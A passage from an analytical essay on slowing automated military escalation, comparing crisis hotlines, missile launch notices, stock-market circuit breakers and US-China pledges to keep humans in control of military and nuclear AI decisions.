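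On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched what appeared to be a ballistic missile towards the Pacific. Five weeks later 41 countries asked all relevant governments to give at least 24 hours' notice of missile launches, saying that recent tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches*. The Hague Code of Conduct, which 145 countries have joined but China has not, already calls for advance notice. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* notes, however, that the code has no clear deadline and no firm definition of the missiles it covers.

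### The warning centre that never opened

Launch notices cover only what a rival intends to launch. In the late 1990s the United States and Russia planned to compare what their sensors detected as well. Steinbruner, in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, explained why Russia's poor sensors were also a problem for the United States. American satellites could detect a large attack within a few minutes, and radars could confirm it about 15 minutes before impact. Russia could not continuously watch all the likely directions of attack by even one method, so it was more likely to believe it was under attack when it was not.

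In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share missile warning data, but the talks stopped the next spring when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. They restarted partly because both countries feared that computers might fail at the start of 2000. For almost four weeks that winter, 18 Russian officers worked with Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado, and both sides reportedly found the experience pleasant.

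In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to build a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), each country would report the launches it detected "in near real time, if possible", giving the time, place, heading and type of missile, and the expected time and place of impact if known. Reports would start with the two countries' own long-range missiles and later include those of other countries. Neither country would hand over raw data or reveal which satellite or radar had detected a launch.

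Steinbruner doubted that this would be enough in a crisis. Officers would learn whether a launch involved one missile or several, but not how many there were. The reported figures would come without error estimates, so officers could not easily compare them with their own. The agreement specified headings to the nearest degree. For a missile that flies 10,000 kilometres, one degree moves the point of impact by about 110 kilometres, so nobody could tell from the heading alone whether the attack was aimed at missile silos or at a city an hour's drive away.

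Trust would have been an even greater difficulty. Suppose that Russian radars show American missiles on their way, while the Americans at the centre report no launch. If the alarm is false, their report is true. If the attack is real, they have every reason to send the same report. Let *q* be the chance that a real attack would appear in the shared data despite any effort to hide it. If the Americans always report correctly when there has been no launch, then:

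*odds of an attack after the report = odds before the report × (1 − q)*

The Russian officers learn nothing from the report when *q* is zero, but when *q* is 0.9, officers who had put the chance of an attack at 50 percent would lower it to about 9 percent. Raw data that nobody could secretly edit would raise *q*. Steinbruner thought reassurance would be strongest if both countries shared all their sensor data as it arrived and ran the same algorithms on it. But raw data would also reveal how good American satellites were, which the United States wanted to keep secret. Some Russian experts suggested starting with full data on launches from a third country such as Iran. This was sensible because neither side would have much reason to lie about those launches.

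The centre never got far enough to test any of this. The agreement left who would pay taxes on the equipment and who would be liable for damage to later talks, and it barred construction until the countries had settled liability. In 2001 the new Bush administration put the project under review. When Bush and Putin met that June, the building chosen for the centre stood abandoned on an overgrown lot. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said that year that the centre might be ready for testing by the end of 2002 if the legal disputes ended soon, Fox News reported.

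Jamison was still working on them in June 2008, when he travelled to Moscow for talks about liability. The U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), a leaked cable, records the American delegates' examples of what might go wrong, including a drunken visitor destroying the computers and an accident in the car park. The Russians were willing to rule out claims between the two governments, but they refused to exempt American contractors from Russian law because their foreign ministry could not justify that to parliament.

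By 2007 the centre also had a larger problem than the legal disputes. Two Russian officials told Arms Control Today that year that Moscow would lose interest if the United States put missile interceptors in Poland, because it would not want to reveal details of its warning system (*U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*). The legal disputes look more like a symptom than the cause of the failure, because the two governments had settled the same questions for a more contentious project in 2006 and could probably have done so here if their leaders had cared enough. The agreement was due to expire in June 2010, and the centre never opened.

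### Calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed at a Chinese base with 24 people on board. American officials tried for hours without success to telephone their Chinese counterparts, and the US ambassador did not get a meeting at the foreign ministry until that evening. China released the crew after 11 days, once the US government had sent a letter saying it was very sorry.

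In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence ministers. China declined, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already cancelled some military talks in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. High-level military contacts resumed only after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

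The telephones worked in both cases, but Chinese officials chose not to use them. Part of the reason may be that an officer can say little until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position. Some Chinese experts also compare crisis channels to a seat belt for a reckless driver. They argue that American commanders may send ships and aircraft closer to China if they expect a telephone call to contain any accident, and that uncertainty makes them more careful. This argument is coherent for routine surveillance flights, but following it in a fast crisis is dangerous because a government that gets no answer has to rely on its own sensors and on whatever software interprets them.

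### India and Pakistan in 2022 and 2025

The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a hotline between their directors of military operations since 1971. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. It was over Pakistan for less than four minutes. A hotline call could hardly have changed what Pakistan did in those minutes, but India could have used one to explain the crash before Pakistani leaders discussed a response.

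Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. The Pakistani military made the incident public the next day, and India acknowledged the accident on 11 March. The two countries have an agreement on advance notice of missile tests, but it covers only ballistic missiles and could not have covered an accident. Pakistan probably stayed calm mainly because it could see that a single missile had landed without exploding, at a time when the two countries were not in a crisis. India's two days of silence would have been much more dangerous if the missile had landed during the fighting three years later.

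That fighting began on 7 May 2025, when India struck sites in Pakistan after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India's director of military operations said he tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart soon after the strikes to explain them. He was told that a severe response was inevitable. The attacks grew over the next three days until each side was hitting the other's air bases. Perry World House describes the conflict as a rare case of conventional war between nuclear powers and notes that it escalated quickly.

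On 10 May, after American officials had telephoned both governments, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart at 3.35 in the afternoon, Indian time. They agreed to stop firing at five o'clock, though there was more firing that evening before the ceasefire took hold. Washington claimed to have brokered it, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly. On either account, the hotline let the armies arrange a ceasefire quickly once their leaders wanted one. It had not slowed the fighting on 7 May, when Pakistan's leaders still meant to retaliate.

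### Cheap agreements and deliberate ambiguity

Hotlines and incident rules have outlasted the INF Treaty, the limits on tanks in Europe and New START. They cost little to run, and each side gives roughly as much as it receives. They also reveal almost nothing about a country's weaknesses, so the conflict between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman described hardly arises. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* adds that neither the hotline nor the risk reduction centres came from a formal treaty, so no treaty's collapse could end them.

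A government also has a selfish reason to keep sending launch notices, because they protect it from a mistaken response. The New START data exchange instead helped the United States and Russia count each other's forces. Fortune (2023) reported that both countries had stopped it by late March 2023, but launch notices continued. The Joint Data Exchange Center had none of the advantages of launch notices, since it needed a building and a budget, would have helped Russia more than the United States, and might have exposed the quality of both countries' sensors.

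None of these measures can remove uncertainty that one side wants to keep. On 14 March 2023 Russian fighters harassed an American drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it before one of them struck its propeller. The two defence ministers spoke the next day, which may have kept the incident from escalating. But the Russian pilots had already shown that they objected to American flights there, and better communications would not have stopped them.

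The effect on delegation to AI is probably modest for a similar reason. Armed forces will still want software that interprets events in case a rival gives no explanation or they do not believe the one it gives.

### What still works in 2026

Most of the US–Russian channels that save time in an emergency still exist. In June 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the hotlines with Washington were working and that Russia would keep its arrangements on missile launches and large strategic exercises, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026). Russian officials have an interest in appearing responsible, but the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium reported in August that both countries were still sending launch notices. Russia's foreign ministry said the same month that it sent them on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали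 несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

Contacts between the armed forces have partly recovered. In February the United States and Russia agreed to resume the high-level military dialogue that Washington had halted just before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Reuters' *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026). Alexander Grushko, another Russian deputy foreign minister, said in October that Russia and NATO had an emergency channel and used it when necessary, according to Ramazanov's *В МИД рассказали о канале экстренной связи между Россией и НАТО* (2026). It is less clear whether the American and Russian navies still meet every year to review incidents at sea.

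Governments hold fewer talks on the problems that could lead them to use these channels. Ryabkov said in May that the two countries had no dialogue on strategic stability. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, in a declaration that Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026). Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they announced no specific steps. A launch notification agreement between Washington and Beijing would be a modest first step, since each already has one with Moscow.

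## Trading halts and delays in automated stock markets

Hotlines and launch notices work only if people have time to read a message and answer it. In stock markets, computer programs trade in millionths of a second, and exchanges and regulators have deliberately slowed them. Economists have measured some of the effects, but nobody can yet measure the effects of slowing automated warfare.

Writers on autonomous weapons often cite the circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. Defense One (2015) described a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker" for weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made the best-known comparison in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He wrote that regulators had contained sudden market crashes with circuit breakers, but that battlefields had nothing similar to stop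 a "flash war". In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said a speed limit on warfare was appealing but he did not know how to create one.

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton are more hopeful. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, they propose a treaty requiring a circuit breaker in every military AI system. If fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back attacks by all sides, while surveillance continued.

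### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated what followed. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length.

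The company left the sale to a program that was set to sell at a target rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, volume rose and the program sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. in New York. By then there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day, and the program still had about 40,000 to sell. The price fell another 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that owns the futures exchange.

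At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no orders until it reopened trading with an auction, like the one that starts each trading day. The price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its earlier level. The halt did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40.

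CME Group (2010), Duffy's company, credited the pause with giving traders time to place the orders that turned the market around. CME had an interest in this explanation, but a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. On 6 May many traders were willing to buy at higher prices and needed only a moment to place their orders. A pause in fighting could help in the same way if neither side wanted to escalate, but it would not dissuade a government that had planned an attack.

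The crash is also weaker evidence for a flash war than it first appears. Kirilenko and colleagues compared E-mini trades on 6 May with those of the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, although Brown, Gould and Hamilton call high-frequency trading programs the main drivers of the crash. The high-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. The regulators traced the crash to a person's decision to let a program sell regardless of price, when traders were already nervous. Slowing a market or a war cannot stop someone from giving such an instruction, though it can limit the damage.

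### Price limits after the crash

US exchanges had adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987. According to SEC testimony, it did not halt trading on 6 May because the Dow Jones index's largest fall that day, 9.16 percent, was too small to trigger it.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The halt had to be uniform because traders could otherwise move to an exchange that was still open. During the flash crash on 6 May, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some stocks on its own, and Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* reported that regulators at first suspected that this had made the crash worse. Their final report did not treat it as a main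 cause.

In 2013, a system called "limit up–limit down" began to replace the June 2010 rule. It blocks any trade outside a moving band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, whereas the earlier rule reacted only after trades at extreme prices had occurred. For most large companies the band is 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

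Regulators also changed the market-wide breaker in 2013. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. In March 2020 the 7 percent limit halted trading four times in ten days, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told her that the market had shown no obvious signs of breaking down and would probably have been fine without the halts.

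### Removing the reward for speed

Circuit breakers are for emergencies, but economists and exchanges have also tried to make speed less profitable on ordinary days. When news moves a price in Chicago, orders waiting in New Jersey are out of date for a fraction of a second. A fast trader can fill them at the old price before their owners withdraw them, so trading firms spend heavily to be slightly faster than one another.

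The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). According to WatersTechnology's *IEX Hits Back at NYSE, Nasdaq*, it does this by putting 61 kilometres between the point where traders connect and the computer that matches their orders. Light takes about 300 microseconds to travel that far through glass fibre. Some orders at IEX follow the wider market price automatically, and the exchange updates these without the delay, so the outdated price has usually gone by the time a fast trader's order arrives.

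*Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) reviews the research on such delays and finds that exchanges that adopt them tend to have narrower spreads, the gaps between the prices at which investors can buy and sell. Markets Media reported a similar finding by Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, for the stocks most likely to encounter IEX's delay. The effect on the market as a whole is unclear. IEX handled only about 2 percent of trading, and the Canadian exchange Alpha changed its fees when it introduced a delay, so economists cannot easily separate the effect of the delay from that of the fee change.

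The most useful result for the comparison with war comes from a laboratory market run by the economists Khapko and Zoican. Participants spent 20 percent less on speed when they could cancel their old orders at once but had to wait to fill other people's. When every order waited equally long, they spent as much as before. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than a competitor keeps that lead if both have to wait 350 microseconds.

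In the same way, a measure that slows two armed forces equally leaves the faster one ahead. This hardly matters for a missile warning, where the time pressure is imposed on leaders and extra minutes help those on both sides. But in a duel between drones or targeting systems, where each side chooses to act fast, an equal delay would leave both with as much reason to automate as before.

Cramton, Budish and Shim proposed a more thorough remedy in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then execute them together in an auction at a single price, instead of processing them one at a time in order of arrival. Arriving first within the interval would give a trader no advantage, so traders would have to compete by offering better prices.

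Speed would still help if news broke just before an auction and only the faster trader could react in time. For news that arrives at a random moment:

*chance that speed helps = speed advantage ÷ length of the interval*

With an advantage of 100 microseconds and an interval of 100,000 microseconds (a tenth of a second), the chance is one in a thousand. Even then, several fast traders would have to outbid one another. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that the auctions should attract more orders and so make small flash crashes less likely.

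The evidence for these auctions is mostly theoretical. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite an estimate that spreads would be 17 percent lower in a hypothetical market without races to fill outdated orders. Some European exchanges hold periodic auctions, but these differ from the proposed design and have attracted little trading.

Exchanges that slow down voluntarily also risk losing business. In 2016 the European exchange Aquis barred firms that trade with their own money from filling other traders' waiting orders. Its spreads fell by 11 percent, but it later lifted the ban because its customers wanted more trading and faster execution. NYSE opposed IEX's delay, but after regulators approved it, NYSE proposed the same delay for a smaller exchange it owned, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*. Even with a regulator to protect them from fraud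 and enforce their contracts, few exchanges have chosen to be slower than their competitors.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock markets. A fall of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the market's fall reached 5 percent at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). It reached 7 percent soon after trading resumed.

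Three days later the market closed again, 29 minutes after it had opened, and the first halt took up 15 of those minutes, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*. The exchanges announced the same day that they would suspend the circuit breaker. According to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator denied it was the main cause of the slump but admitted it had done more harm than good.

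Many critics blamed the magnet effect. Investors cannot sell their shares during a halt, so as prices approach the limit, some sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes prices closer to the limit. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a breaker. In the model, the breaker lowered prices overall and made them more volatile near the limit.

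They then examined E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the next halt. As the market got closer to a halt, trading increased, further falls became more likely and volatility rose increasingly fast. Some of this would probably have happened without a circuit breaker, because a market usually gets close to its limit by falling sharply, and prices are volatile during sharp falls. The data fit the model but do not show how much of the selling came from fear of a halt.

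Research on China is divided. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5 and 7 percent limits. Both studies cover only four halts on two days. Traders do have an incentive to sell before a halt, but its size in China is uncertain.

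Military commanders would have a similar incentive if they expected a limit to pause the fighting. An army close to a bridge or hilltop would want to take it before the pause, and an air force might use weapons it was about to lose permission to fire. Ceasefires have produced this behaviour. In October 1973, Israeli forces completed their encirclement of an Egyptian army after a UN ceasefire was due to begin. This differs from the re-alerting race, which is a rush to leave a limit already in force.

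The danger that governments will rush to act before a limit takes effect is greatest when the limit begins at some threshold in a crisis, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton's circuit breaker would. A rule that always applies, such as a ban on stationing missiles in a region, has no such threshold. Governments may still hurry to improve their positions before signing it, but they would do so over months of negotiation rather than during a battle.

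Chen also advises regulators to set limits wide enough that ordinary trading does not reach them, and to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working instead of relying on prices alone. Both would be difficult in war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest an "escalation metric" based on the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons. A share index is a single public number that everyone calculates in the same way, but armies hide their size and movements, and each side would have reason to dispute the other's count.

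### No operator for a war

The five-second halt in 2010 stopped all E-mini trading because every trade passed through one exchange's computers. Auctions at short intervals would also need a central operator to hold all the orders and execute them together.

No one can halt the forces of rival states the way an exchange can halt trading. Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that combat lacks the "centralized control" on which a circuit breaker depends, and they want a treaty to supply it. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent, but it monitors the ban on those weapons by inspecting chemicals and factories over months and years. It cannot stop an attack in progress, and software is much easier than a factory to alter after an inspection.

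Suppose two states install circuit breakers that pause their weapons when fighting escalates, and one secretly disables its own. Only the other state's weapons will then pause. A trader who finds one exchange slowed can send an order to another, but an army whose weapons have paused may lose the battle. Each state would therefore have a strong reason to disable its breaker in case the other had done so.

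A breaker that worked perfectly could still favour an aggressor, who might seize territory quickly and then keep it because of the pause. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want the metric to capture subtler forms of aggression and the rules to allow a proportionate defence. They accept that defenders might still suffer short-term defeats, but consider this better than a wider war. A small country with little territory to lose might disagree, and each exception for self-defence would give both sides another reason to keep firing.

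### More time without more people

The market measures differ enormously in how much time they add, and most of them add too little for a person to use.

| Measure | Time added | What a person could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| IEX's delay | 350 microseconds | Nothing |
| Proposed auctions | Up to a tenth of a second | Nothing |
| E-mini halt in 2010 | 5 seconds | Notice the halt and perhaps cancel an order |
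| Halt in a single US stock | 5 minutes | Check the news and change a program's instructions |
| First market-wide US halt | 15 minutes | Confer with colleagues and decide whether to keep trading |

The shortest delays were meant to make programs compete on price, not to bring human traders back. Budish (2016) described intervals of a hundredth or a tenth of a second as "a long time for a computer". The halt of May 2010 was also automatic, and programs were free to resume trading five seconds later. The halt's success is therefore poor support for the idea of a human circuit breaker.

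After the 1987 crash, regulators designed the first market-wide halts to give investors time to take a breath and gather information before they traded again. A 15-minute halt allows this, and it is longer than an American president would have to decide how to respond to a missile attack. But trading firms can wait out the halt and restart the same programs with the same instructions. They use programs partly because these are cheaper than people and can follow thousands of prices at once, and a pause changes neither reason. Likewise, armies that delegate to AI to save staff or process more data would have no reason to stop just because a tempo limit gave them more time.

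## US–Chinese pledges to keep humans in control of military AI

Diplomats who worry about delegating military decisions to AI have mostly tried to restrict the AI. Such a restriction can be written in a single sentence and doesn't require anyone to move missiles. The United States and China have taken this approach further than any other rivals. In November 2024 they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they added talks on AI, a channel for reporting incidents and, if one American official is right, a broader promise about military operations.

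### What the two governments agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Asia Financial reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the statement.

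The next step came when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Shortly before the visit, US officials had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The White House then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese State Council published almost the same text, differing mainly in its use of "AI" instead of President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Neither explains how the channel would work. In *U.S. and China agree to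 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The broadest reported pledge is also the least certain. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, carried in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control, which is a broader idea and only Xi's view. Trump warned at the same talks that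 regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
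| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Not mentioned |

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but he worded the promise in three different ways. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of not letting AI be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The last version would permit almost everything that armies now do with AI. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, or about one every four minutes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A president who ordered that campaign would have satisfied the last version even if software had then chosen every target.

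### Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations

The United States had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, in a paper for that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three countries pledged to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes this pledge broader than the statement Biden and Xi agreed on, because it also covers the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding. The US–Chinese statement covers only the decision itself, so it does not apply to software used to warn a leader of an attack.

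Russia did not join the 2022 promise. In May 2024 a US State Department official publicly urged Russia and China to match it, and only China has since moved towards it. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has accepted that humans should remain in control but argued that each state should choose how. Under that position, Moscow could count a system like Perimeter as human-controlled, since a few officers were supposed to give the final order.

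In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, with more than 110 states in favour. It urged nuclear-armed states to declare publicly that these systems would stay under human control and could not start a nuclear decision on their own. The United States and Russia voted against it, even though Washington had already accepted the principle. The American vote suggests that nuclear powers would rather make such promises in their own words than have other states write them.

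### The case for a simple promise

The pledge applies to the last decision before a nuclear war, which would be the worst possible result of a machine's mistake. Most plans to take missiles off alert failed because the same delay would have hurt Russia more than the United States. The pledge avoids that problem, since a country with 600 warheads can promise human control as easily as one with 3,700, and neither has to move submarines or admit inspectors.

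The pledge can also make automation harder to propose within a government, because an officer who wants to automate part of the launch process would have to persuade a leader to go back on a public commitment. US law is a further obstacle, since the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers notes. China has no comparable public law, but its officials have kept repeating the principle. Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control.

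It also helps that governments made the pledge early. Giving up a weapon is hardest once an army has built it and trained people to use it, as the spread of hypersonic gliders has shown. No government is publicly known to have put AI in charge of a launch, so keeping the pledge doesn't require dismantling anything.

### An easy promise

The main objection rests on the same fact. AI Frontiers' essay argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to rule out something they would never have considered. Political leaders do not delegate their most important decision, it argues, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI project requests published by the Chinese military, none of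 which involved nuclear decisions.

Another reason is that AI offers less practical help with using nuclear weapons, which are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. In a conventional war, an army may have to find a moving launcher, hit it and check the result within minutes, then start again.

This argument is persuasive for leaders who expect to be alive and in contact with their forces, but weaker for those who fear that an attack will kill them first, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. The evidence about Chinese procurement is also limited, because a military that wanted to automate something so sensitive would be unlikely to advertise for contractors. The objection therefore shows that the two countries gave up little by making the pledge in 2024, but it doesn't rule out that a future leader would be tempted to break it.

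A more serious version of the objection is that a leader could personally make the final decision, as promised, after relying on AI at every earlier stage. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called the 2024 statement an important point of agreement, even though both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI study on which Saalman also worked, lists three main uses for AI: helping to detect an attack, guide weapons to their targets, and analyse data or recommend actions for decision makers.

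### What a rival could check

States have not agreed on what human control means. Su and colleagues report that a country may equate it with a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, or a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. A system that launches unless an officer stops it might qualify under the second definition but not the first. The United States and China also define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. The American definition includes the infrastructure leaders use to learn what is happening, while the Chinese term refers mainly to software for technical command systems. An agreement that used the phrase without defining it could cover early warning in one country but not the other.

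Even with better definitions, a rival could not see whether a government was complying. Suppose American inspectors visited a Chinese command post and watched an officer confirm an order before the computer would send it. They would know only that the approval step existed on that computer on that day. A technician could remove it after they left by changing a setting or loading new software, and no satellite would detect the change. To be sure the step remained in place, the inspectors would need continuous access to the code and communications of China's nuclear command. They would also learn how to disrupt that command, so neither country is likely to grant such access. This is an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described.

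The lack of verification is a limited problem for nuclear weapons, as it is for a promise not to launch on warning. A government that secretly automated its retaliation would not gain the ability to disarm its rival, and the system would not deter enemies who did not know about it. The main danger to the rival would be an accident, which the cheating government also has reason to avoid.

The promise Bessent described would be much easier to exploit. In a conventional war, a force that drops human approval may hit its targets sooner than an opponent that keeps it. Each side would therefore have a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating, and neither could prove it was complying.

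A government can also keep the approval step and still leave the person with nothing to do but agree. If a leader always acts on the software's recommendation:

*chance of a mistaken launch = chance of a false warning × chance that the person misses the error*

Suppose a leader with ten minutes and separate sensor data catches nine out of ten errors, while a leader with one minute catches one in ten. The second leader misses nine times as many errors, but both have complied with the wording of the pledge.

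### Confidence-building measures for AI

Lonergan argues that the September 2026 agreements resemble the confidence-building measures of the Cold War and should not be mistaken for arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. In her account, both governments want the military advantages of AI but worry about how it could affect nuclear decisions, so they find it easier to accept talks that do not limit their competition.

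Her classification is right. The nuclear pledge restricts what AI may decide, while the incident channel is a tempo limit, like the Cold War hotlines, because it acts on communication. If it works, officials will find out sooner whether the other government meant to do what its software did.

Experts from both countries have suggested uses for the channel. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals.

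Sisson wants only humans to be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Jiang similarly proposes banning AI from attacking nuclear command systems by itself and from deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

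These proposals would extend the pledge to actions that could make a leader believe a nuclear attack had begun, which improves on promising only that a human will make the final decision. But the rule would be no easier to verify, because the victim of a cyberattack usually cannot tell whether a person or a program started it. The rule might even give an attacker an excuse, since a government could blame its software for an intrusion it had ordered.

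Jiang's third idea, a military hotline for AI incidents, is meant for such cases. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same message, a problem that also affects shared missile warning data. The caller could make the message more believable by shutting the program down and telling the victim how to remove it. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do this because it would lose access to the victim's network.

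A new hotline would also need someone to answer it. Chinese officials have refused American calls before, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks their leaders may take days to settle on a response, whereas cyberattacks between automated systems could escalate within minutes. The hotline would help only if Beijing authorised the officers who answer it to say something useful, even if only that they were investigating.

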